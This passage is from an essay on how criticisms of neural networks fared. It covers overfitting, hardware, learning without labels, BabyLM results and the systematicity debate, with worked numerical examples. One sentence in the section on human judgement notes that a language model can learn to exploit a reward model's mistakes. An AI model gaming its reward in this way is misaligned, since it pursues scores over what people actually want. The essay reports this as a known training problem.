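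The precautions against overfitting were more important. AlexNet had 50 weights for every training photograph, and its designers said in their slides that it "overfits a lot". So they trained it on random patches of the photographs and on mirror images. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that units can't rely too heavily on particular others. Without these measures the network overfitted badly, and without the random patches its designers would have had to make it much smaller. Rectified units sped up training, and a smaller test network learned about six times faster with them.

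In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader to try to separate the effects of data and computing power from those of better methods. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used a similar set, shrunk to the same 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days in 1989 and about 90 seconds on his laptop. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%, close to the original's 5%. He then added newer techniques one at a time, and separately tried a training set seven times larger.

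| Version | Training digits | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a loss function designed for classification | 7,291 | 87 |
| And a rule that adapts the step size for each weight | 7,291 | 72 |
| And digits shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| And dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 network with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the newer techniques and more data | 50,000 | 24 |

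At this small size, three decades of new techniques reduced errors by about 60%, more than the extra data did. But the biggest single gain came from shifting the digits, an easy way to make more data. The full set of techniques also needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989.

Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements and thought that further large gains would require a bigger network. Many later inventions, such as residual connections, help mainly in networks far larger than anyone could train in 1989, so researchers at the time had little chance of discovering the need for them. Faster computers made some methods useful for the first time, and those methods then made it worth buying more computers. It therefore makes little sense to attribute, say, 70% of AlexNet's success to resources and 30% to method.

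The claim that neural networks do not work on large, realistic problems accurately described the 1990s but was wrong about the method itself. The people who made it could not have run the experiment that would have shown their mistake.

### Whether hardware picks the winners

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that such mistakes are common. In her view, an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks are her main example of a good idea that lost for decades.

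An ordinary processor exchanges numbers with its memory through a single narrow channel. Training a deep network means multiplying large tables of numbers, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. In the 1980s several groups built specialised parallel computers, but most were designed for symbolic AI programs written in LISP or Prolog. A few companies and laboratories later made chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Graphics processors eventually provided the computing power, and sales to video gamers paid for their development.

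One example suggests how much the type of processor mattered. For *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network at Google for three days on 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker notes that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The speeds above allow a rough estimate for neural networks. In the tests of 2009 and 2010, GPUs were up to 40 or 70 times faster than ordinary processors of the same period. If computing power per euro grew by 100 to 1,000 times per decade, ordinary processors would have caught up in five to nine years. It might have taken longer, because the clock speed of single processors had almost stopped rising.

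On this estimate, the poor match between networks and ordinary processors caused perhaps a decade of delay, whereas Hooker describes about three decades. For the rest of that time, computers of every kind were too slow. Even with a perfectly designed chip, researchers in 1995 would also have lacked the labelled photographs to train a network. Hooker is right that hardware affected which ideas looked promising, but she gives too little weight to data.

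Hooker's warning about the present is harder to assess. Chip designers now build processors around the operations that today's networks use most, which makes unusual designs expensive to test. Her example is the capsule network, an image classifier meant to cope better with rotated objects, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Capsule networks may also have deeper flaws, but this is difficult to find out while they run so slowly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that hardware built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a rival approach to language modeling.

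Researchers have some influence over this. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to produce them.

### Training runs in 2026

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that keeps records of AI systems. The largest training run for which the institute has a figure, that of Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a billion times AlexNet's total.

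Some newer models have probably used more, but their developers have not published figures. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate of about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, roughly what 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in three months at 40% of their top speed. The number of weights has grown much less than the amount of computation. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a model with a trillion weights, about 17,000 times as many as AlexNet, of which only 35 billion are active at a time.

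The computing power used in training runs has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers have partly made up the difference by training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to their longer duration. It expects that runs may stop getting longer around 2027, after which developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

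## Learning without labelled data

After 2012, critics argued that neural networks worked only where people had labelled enormous numbers of examples. That limit would rule them out for most of what people learn. AlexNet had learned from about 1,200 labelled photographs in each of 1,000 categories, whereas a child who has seen one giraffe can usually recognise the next.

Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) put "data hungry" first in a list of ten concerns. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately work out whether a friend has one. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

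*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared networks with people more exactly. People can learn to recognise a new handwritten character from a single example. After training for 924 hours of game time on the Atari game Frostbite, a DeepMind network scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions nearly matched the professional, but the one with a published learning curve was still close to random play after two hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert for two minutes and matched the professional's average within 20 minutes of play.

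A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, goals and other games. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person needs some way to acquire and use prior knowledge.

The critics claimed that networks need labels, and that they need far more experience than people do, labelled or not. Frostbite supports only the second claim, since the network learned from the game's score, without labels. Marcus distinguished between the two. He thought learning without labels was useful, but expected it to produce systems that still needed a lot of data.

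### A cake and a gelato

Many leading neural network researchers shared the worry about labels. Marcus quotes a 2017 interview in which Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data. According to the interviewer, Hinton suggested that entirely new methods would probably have to be invented.

In a 2016 talk, LeCun, by then head of AI research at Facebook, compared the kinds of learning to parts of a cake. "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning," he said (quoted in Synced, 2019). Learning from labels was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", meaning that the training targets come from the data themselves. The company still described labels as a bottleneck in 2021, when Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* said it was impossible to label everything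 in the world.

At Berkeley, the same question led to a bet. In 2014 a system called R-CNN became the best at finding and outlining objects in PASCAL VOC, a fairly small collection of photographs. Its network trained first on ImageNet's labels and then on PASCAL's. Alexei Efros was surprised that training on ImageNet helped, because the two collections had very different categories. He wondered whether the labels had helped or only the extra pictures.

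Efros made a bet with Jitendra Malik on 23 September 2014. If, within a year, some method matched or beat R-CNN on PASCAL VOC detection without any extra human annotations, Malik would buy Efros a gelato (Efros, 2023, *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!*).

Efros lost the bet, but four papers on self-supervised learning appeared at a major vision conference that December, including one he co-authored. In that paper, a network learned to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. Knowing that a cat's ears are above its mouth helps with this task, but the network also learned an easier method. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and the resulting colour fringes showed where in the photograph a patch came from. The researchers had to remove most of the colour information to prevent the network from using them.

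A detector scored 46.3 out of 100 on PASCAL VOC with this pre-training, 40.7 with no pre-training, and 54.2 when pre-trained with ImageNet's labels. Pre-training without labels therefore gave about two-fifths of the improvement that pre-training with labels did, at least with the methods of 2015.

### Targets taken from the data

The most successful self-supervised task is predicting the next word. Suppose a text reads "The mango was ripe, so she decided to eat", and the network is given every word except the last. For simplicity, only three words can come next. The network gives "eat" and "slice" a score of 1 each and "read" a score of 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

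The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. Here it is −ln 0.42, or 0.86. A certain and correct prediction would have a loss of 0, and a confident wrong one would have a very large loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's score is p − 1 for the actual next word, and for every other word it is that word's probability. One step of size 1 against these slopes, applied directly to the scores, changes them to 1.58, 0.58 and −0.16, which raises the probability of "eat" to 0.65. In a real network, backpropagation carries the slopes back to the weights, as it does with labelled examples. Hinton's suspicion was misplaced in this respect, because the remedy kept backpropagation and changed only the source of the targets.

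A transformer can make all its predictions for a passage at once if each position receives information only from earlier ones. A passage of 1,000 tokens then supplies 999 prediction targets. Some can be predicted from grammar alone, but others require facts or reasoning. For example, the name that follows "the murderer was" in a detective story depends on the whole plot.

Masked prediction hides words in the middle of a text instead. The network sees the words on both sides, which makes the task easier and the method well suited to classifying or searching text, but only the hidden words serve as training targets. Google hid 15% of the tokens when training its 2018 model BERT. Masking also works for photographs, though designers typically hide about three-quarters of the picture because small gaps are easy to fill by copying what surrounds them.

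Contrastive learning doesn't fill in missing data. It takes two random crops of each photograph, changes their colours, and trains the network to give crops of the same photograph similar features. If that were the whole task, the network could give every picture the same features and score perfectly. So the loss also rewards differences between photographs:

loss = −ln( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) ).

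Here s₁ is the similarity between the two crops of one photograph, s₂ and the rest are similarities to other photographs, and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. The loss is the same as the next-word loss, with photographs in place of words. Suppose τ is 0.5, the matching crop has a similarity of 0.8, and two other photographs have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. The matching crop's share is then 4.95 / (4.95 + 3.32 + 1.22) = 0.52, and the loss is 0.65. If training changes the similarities to 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the share rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. The photograph at 0.6 affects training more than the one at 0.1, because the network is more likely to confuse it with the original.

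Efros points out that choosing how to alter the image crops is itself a kind of supervision. A designer who changes the colours trains the network to ignore colour, which helps with recognising chairs but not with choosing ripe mangoes.

Captions can take the place of the second crop. One network turns photographs into features, another does the same for text, and the contrastive loss trains them to match each photograph with its own caption among thousands of others. To classify a new photograph, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a giraffe", and picks the description whose features are most similar to the photograph's. The method still relies on human work, since people wrote the captions, but they wrote them for other readers, and nobody had to pay for them or fix a list of categories beforehand.

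### How much a label tells the network

A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. ImageNet's 1.2 million labels therefore carry at most about 1.5 megabytes. AlexNet used these labels to set 60 million weights. LeCun (2019) estimates that learning from labels provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and that learning from rewards provides only a few bits for some examples.

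Text supplies far more information to learn from than image labels do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token to be predicted carries at most 15.6 bits, so together they carry at most about 590 gigabytes, some 400,000 times as much as ImageNet's labels.

These figures are upper limits, and they count all bits, whether or not they are useful. Random labels carry as many bits as true ones, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that a network learns nothing of value from them. Much of what makes text hard to predict is of little use too, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large". The comparison still shows why labels were unlikely ever to provide as many bits as text. The text already existed, and paying people to produce 590 gigabytes of labels would have been impractical.

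### From fine-tuning to a few examples

In January 2018, the same month as Marcus's article, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a method for training a network first to predict the next word and then to classify texts. With 100 labelled examples, a network trained this way did as well as one trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

OpenAI's first GPT model followed in June. It was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, then on labelled examples for each of 12 language tasks, and beat the best earlier results on nine of them. In October BERT, trained on 3.3 billion words, raised the score on a standard collection of such tasks from GPT's 72.8 to 80.5. The gain was large where labels were scarce. One task in the collection, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had only 2,500 labelled examples. GPT got 56% right, barely better than guessing, and BERT got 70%.

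Both models still needed labels for each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it was asked to continue, without any change to its weights. In Efros's example, the prompt gives "Je suis désolé" with its English translation, followed by "J'adore la glace", and the model continues with "I love ice cream".

GPT-3's developers tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its input, usually between 10 and 100. It got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 100% with many, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. Its score on a set of trivia questions rose from 64% with no examples to 71% with many. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on a harder collection of language tasks, slightly more than a version of BERT trained on all the labelled examples, but less than the 89 scored by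 the best specially trained systems.

The developers also ran a test much like the schmister test, giving GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asking for a sentence using each one. When told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". A few such sentences prove little about how general the ability was in 2020, but they show that a network trained by backpropagation could pick up a new concept from a definition, which Marcus had said deep learning had no mechanism for. Giving these models definitions and instructions has since become the normal way to use them.

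GPT-3 did not answer the other half of the objection, which was about how much data neural networks need. It could learn a word from one sentence because, in Lake and colleagues' terms, it no longer started from scratch. But it had first been trained on an enormous amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

### Photographs without labels

Image networks took longer, and met the bet's terms in spirit only in November 2019, four years late, when Kaiming He, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced a contrastive method called MoCo. It compares each crop of a photograph with a long queue of features from earlier photographs, so it doesn't need to process thousands of pictures at once. Networks pre-trained this way, without labels, beat networks pre-trained with ImageNet's labels on seven detection and outlining tasks, including PASCAL VOC.

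MoCo was still well behind networks trained on labels at classifying ImageNet itself. Researchers usually measure this by freezing the network and training one final layer on its features, using all 1.2 million labels. With MoCo's features, the top prediction was correct for 60.6% of images, compared with about 76.5% for a network of the same size trained entirely on labels. In February 2020 a Google team that included Hinton reached 69.3% with SimCLR, a simpler method that relied on stronger changes to the crops. A version four times as wide matched the 76.5%, but had roughly 15 times as many weights.

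Efros calls this way of testing a "big mistake", because the final layer has about 2 million weights, which are trained on labels. SimCLR's other test, which is more relevant to the critics' claim, used only 1% of the labels, about 13 photographs per category. A network trained on only these labelled photographs left the right category out of its top five guesses 52% of the time. With SimCLR's pre-training, the same network's error rate fell to 25%, and the widest version's was 14%. A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18% with 100 times as many labels.

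OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, learned from 400 million photographs paired with text from the internet. Its first guess was correct for 76.2% of ImageNet images, though it had not trained on any ImageNet labels. It did less well on things that people rarely photograph and describe. It identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, a lower share than LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which had trained on 7,291 labelled digits.

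By 2025, networks that learned from pictures alone had almost caught up with those trained on captions at classifying images. Meta's DINOv3 has 7 billion weights and trained on 1.7 billion images. With a final layer trained on labels, it classifies 88.4% of ImageNet images correctly, within about a percentage point of the best caption-trained networks, and it outperforms them at tasks such as outlining objects. Its designers still chose the training images. They filtered a much larger pool to get a balanced selection, and one batch in ten contained only ImageNet photographs, with the labels removed.

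The claim that neural networks need labelled data was wrong about learning to represent language and images, although labels were a bottleneck for the networks of 2012 to 2017.

### Where human judgement came back

A model trained to predict the next word may continue a request instead of carrying it out, because its training loss doesn't distinguish helpful continuations from likely ones. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, as if continuing a worksheet.

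OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in March 2022, used about 40 paid workers to supply that distinction. They first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on these demonstrations with the usual next-word loss. Then they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r such that

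loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse),

where σ is the sigmoid from the first section. If the better answer scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.2, the reward model gives a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first, and the loss is 0.31. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

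People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. The extra training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ranking nine answers gives at most 18.5 bits of information, so all the rankings together contain less than 80 kilobytes, about a twentieth as much as ImageNet's labels. That is far too little to teach a network English, but it can be enough to select among kinds of behaviour that the network has already learned from text.

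A reward model only estimates what people would prefer, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this by checking answers automatically. DeepSeek-R1, published by a Chinese company in January 2025, is the best-known early example of this approach. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started from a model trained mainly on next-word prediction and was given no demonstrations of reasoning. It generated several solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training made the correct solutions more likely and the others less likely.

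Each solution's weight in the update depends on how the rest of the group scored. If 4 solutions out of 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

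LeCun called reinforcement learning the cherry on the cake because its rewards carry so little information, which for R1-Zero was at most one bit per solution. It turned out to matter more than that comparison suggests. It also depends on pretraining, because a network with random weights would never write a correct solution and so would never get a reward. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to using examples for the final model, including several thousand long demonstrations at the start and hundreds of thousands of selected answers later.

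People also have to write problems worth solving and decide what counts as a correct answer. As models improved, this work required doctors, lawyers and programmers more often than casual workers on Mechanical Turk. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that had grown by labelling data. That October Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks for AI developers, said it was paying these experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was discussing spending over $1 billion in the following year on simulated workplaces and other environments for training models.

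Critics could fairly see this spending as partial vindication. Developers no longer need a label for every example, but they still pay a great deal for human judgement about what makes a good answer.

### How much experience a child needs

The claim about quantity has held up much better. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts a child's early experience at 10 million to 100 million words and the training text of modern language models at 1 trillion to 10 trillion, at least 10,000 times as many.

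Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that these limits are closer to the number of words a person might encounter in their first 13 years. A common test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare the main results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*.

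| Learner | Words of training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, predicts the next word | 100 million | 0.75 |
| ELC-BERT, predicts masked words | 10 million | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT, does both | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT, does both | 100 million | 0.86 |
| Individual adults | | about 0.89 |
| Adults' combined answers | | 0.96 |

On this test the gap is fairly small, and the training task matters more than a tenfold increase in text. But several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The models also do far worse on rarer constructions. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test built from examples linguists use to argue that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar.

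Forming questions is especially hard for language models trained on small amounts of text. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first gives the ungrammatical "is the man who tall is happy?" Models trained on transcripts of speech to children tend not to follow this rule, and GPT-2 did barely better than chance on a similar test whether it was trained on 10 million or 50 million words.

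The word limits also understate how much text the models process. GPT-BERT and its rivals go through their text several times, and ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words processed. The organisers defend this by saying that people can go back over their memories, but Bazin and colleagues note that the organisers offer no evidence that children learn grammar this way. Since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes.

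Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have neither confirmed the argument for inborn grammatical knowledge nor refuted it, as some researchers say they have. They also found that the kind of training text made little consistent difference. GPT-2 got the same score after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. This inference is a little shaky, because researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children helps them learn. In some societies, adults rarely talk to children directly.

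Feng and colleagues trained models on what individual children heard, using recordings from cameras in 20 English-speaking homes. The recordings averaged about 142,000 tokens per family, and a small GPT-2 trained on one family's recordings got 55% right on an easy grammar test with a child's vocabulary. Training on all 20 families' recordings, 2.8 million tokens in total, raised the score to 67%. On a test of everyday knowledge about objects and people, the models stayed at chance, 50%, however much of the data they were trained on. The recordings cover only a small part of each child's life, so these scores are better evidence of how quickly different abilities improve with more data than of what a child's full experience could teach a network.

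Adding pictures to the training text has not yet narrowed the gap, even though children also see and touch the things people talk about. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both text and images beat the organisers' own models. It also found that entries using more computation did much better, even with little text. After the organisers capped the number of passes through the training data the following year, that relationship largely disappeared for text-only models. None of that year's new 100-million-word entries beat the earlier winner, GPT-BERT, on the overall average. The 2026 round keeps the same upper limit and, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), adds a track for models that learn several languages.

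The organisers also wanted to test the models with instructions and examples in the prompt, as GPT-3's developers had. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had to drop this, because models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from a prompt. The paper cites earlier work on the internal mechanism for such learning, in which units find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. This mechanism appears only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 times the challenge's largest allowance. The ability that best answers Marcus's schmister example therefore still seems to need far more text than any child hears.

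## Objections from cognitive science: systematic thought and forgetting

More data and computing power were not enough to answer two objections from psychology. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. A year later, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a network could lose nearly everything it had learned before when it learned something new.

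### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book may be able to say only one of these, because each phrase can be learned without the others. Vocabulary is like the phrase book in this respect, since a person may know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer", but grammar isn't. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of grammar systematicity and think that thought has it too. They were prepared to bet that animals also have it, so that a creature able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

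Their second premise is that symbols explain this. If the mind stores the thought that John loves Mary as LOVES(John, Mary), an expression built from three parts by a rule, then it already has everything it needs to build LOVES(Mary, John).

The third premise is that a neural network has no such parts unless someone adds them. In the simplest case, one unit stands for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and a network can have one unit without the other. Splitting the thought into features such as "John-as-lover" and "Mary-as-loved" doesn't help, because "John-as-lover" is no more closely related to "John-as-loved" than to any other feature. A designer could always include both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory also has to explain how nature produces only minds that are complete in this way.

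This leaves supporters of networks with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, it is systematic only by accident. If they do have parts, and the network's operations respond to how those parts are arranged, then the network is a symbol system running on units, much as a program runs on transistors. Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no principled objection" to networks used this way, but thought psychologists would then learn little about thinking from them.

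So the argument was never that a network could not behave systematically. The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the argument but concede that a symbol system can have gaps too, for example if a rule allows only John to come first. That restriction requires an extra rule, so symbols make systematicity the simplest option but do not guarantee it.

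### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, accepted that thoughts have structure and looked for a way to represent that structure in a network. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* presents his method, the tensor product representation. The method describes each thing and each role by a list of numbers. To put a thing in a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds the results for all the roles.

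Suppose the vector for John is (2, 1), the vector for Mary is (1, 3), and the vectors for the roles of lover and loved are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Four units can then represent either "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John".

| | Values of the four units |
|---|---|
| John as lover | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1, −1, 3, −3 |
| "John loves Mary" (sum) | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| Mary as lover | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| John as loved | 2, −2, 1, −1 |
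| "Mary loves John" (sum) | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

To find the lover in the first thought, the network averages the first two values and then the last two. This gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which together represent John. The same calculation on the second thought gives 1 and 3, which represent Mary. A network that can store one thought in this way can store the other.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that in a symbol system, a part is physically present whenever the whole is. But the pattern 3, 1, 4, −2 doesn't contain John's pattern, and they held that something that isn't there can't cause anything. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), points out that they never really argued for this last step. David Chalmers, for one, claimed to have built a network whose operations responded to structure without the parts being present.

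The averaging above suggests that Chalmers had a point, since an ordinary unit with weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0 responds to who the lover is. But Aydede also thinks this wouldn't free networks from the dilemma, because if Smolensky's networks work, they have a language of thought, and storing its parts in an unusual way is an implementation detail. I think most readers would agree that the harder problem for Smolensky is that he chose the multiplication himself. His method shows that a network can have systematic representations, but not why a trained network would have them.

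### Commands to jump

For nearly thirty years, the evidence on whether trained networks become systematic was mixed. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with the actions they call for. "Jump left", for example, means a left turn followed by a jump. They trained many kinds of recurrent network and tested them on commands that were not in the training data.

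| Commands held back for testing | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks in the last test had seen "run", "run twice", "walk twice" and thousands of examples of "jump", but could not carry out "jump twice". They did better with "turn left" because a left turn is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so they had seen how that action combines with others.

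Lake and Baroni added some combined "jump" commands to the training set to test whether the networks had merely lacked evidence that jumping was like walking. With 8 such commands the score was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks were generalising, but gradually, whereas a rule would have worked at once. Even networks that scored well had odd gaps. One got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. Such a network is very close to the kind of mind Fodor and Pylyshyn said could not exist.

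*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily measure strong generalisation. It also cites an experiment in which a few of many networks, differing only in their starting weights, learned to combine functions properly. That result supports both sides, since it shows that ordinary training can find a systematic solution, but only by luck. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, though their errors were still unsystematic.

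### Training for systematicity

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer but changed the training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, uses a new miniature language in every training episode. The network receives a few examples, such as nonsense words paired with coloured circles, and must translate a new phrase. Because the meanings change between episodes, memorising them doesn't help, and the network has to learn to work out meanings from examples. Its weights stay fixed during testing.

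Twenty-five people did the same kind of task, with 14 examples and 10 phrases to translate. They were right 80.7% of the time, and the network was right 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. On SCAN's "jump" test, a version of the method had an error rate below 1%.

Lake and Baroni had put typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people make them, so the close match with people is less impressive than it looks. They also trained a version only on correct answers, and later critics focused on versions like this.

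Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, apart from the choice of words and colours. On the three worst episodes, which don't represent its typical performance, the network got only 41% to 54% of the answers right. Goodale and Mascarenhas ran a broader test, in which they kept the original examples, generated 100 new phrases and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the phrases right, sometimes got 24 right, and never got the other 25 right. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

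It also failed on rules just outside its training. It was trained on rules that produced between two and eight circles. From examples, it could learn "repeat three times" but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, although it had been trained on lengths three and five. They did not give these new tests to people, but an adult who can repeat something three or five times can presumably also repeat it four times.

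### Larger language models

Results from a network trained on a few invented languages may not apply to one trained on much of the internet. *Information Structure in Mappings* and similar reviews describe pre-trained models as better at such tests, though not perfect, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) calls the evidence for compositionality in large language models "more positive" than for earlier networks. GPT-4 scored only 58% on the coloured-circle task in 2023. Goodale and Mascarenhas still cite that figure in 2026, but it is weak evidence about models three years newer.

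The prompt can affect performance more than the choice of model. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a relative of GPT-3 the SCAN test with long action sequences. It scored 16% with a prompt that contained worked examples, and over 99% when the prompt also showed how to split each command into parts and solve them in order. SCAN had been public for years, but the low first score suggests that the model wasn't simply remembering the answers, although the researchers had supplied some of the structure in the prompt.

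A model may still recall a fact from its training in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. If the fact is in the prompt, models can usually use it in either direction. This isn't quite the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the model can interpret both questions.

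### Whether good behaviour answers the argument

Goodale and Mascarenhas say that it doesn't. In their example, a language has only four sentences, and a machine stores them as a list. The machine behaves perfectly, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. On this view, even a network that never made a mistake would leave the question open. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes a network's behaviour from its internal representations, and takes the original challenge to be about the representations.

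That is a fair reading of the 1988 text. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also predicted that without symbols "gaps in cognitive competence should proliferate arbitrarily", and how networks behave is evidence for or against that prediction. The networks of 2017 had such gaps. Better training has removed many of them but not all, so this half of the argument is much weaker, though not refuted.

The half about explanation depends on whether training can be the mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. As Woydt and colleagues point out, a single systematic network would not prove Fodor and Pylyshyn wrong, but a method that reliably produced such networks would. Meta-learning is a candidate because it penalises every gap in systematicity that turns up in training. So far it isn't reliable enough, and Lake and Baroni say they are modelling adults' skill, not how people acquire it. Even a reliable method might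 produce networks that contain symbol systems, in which case Fodor and Pylyshyn could say they had been right.

The first premise is also open to some doubt. People got about a fifth of the coloured-circle answers wrong, often by following habits such as using one circle per word. Fodor and Pylyshyn would blame limits of memory and attention, and say the underlying ability is intact. That defence is reasonable, but supporters of networks can also use it to explain networks' errors.

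Unlike the theorems about perceptrons, then, the argument never established a limit on what a neural network can do. It is still debated as an argument about what would count as explaining the mind.

### Catastrophic interference

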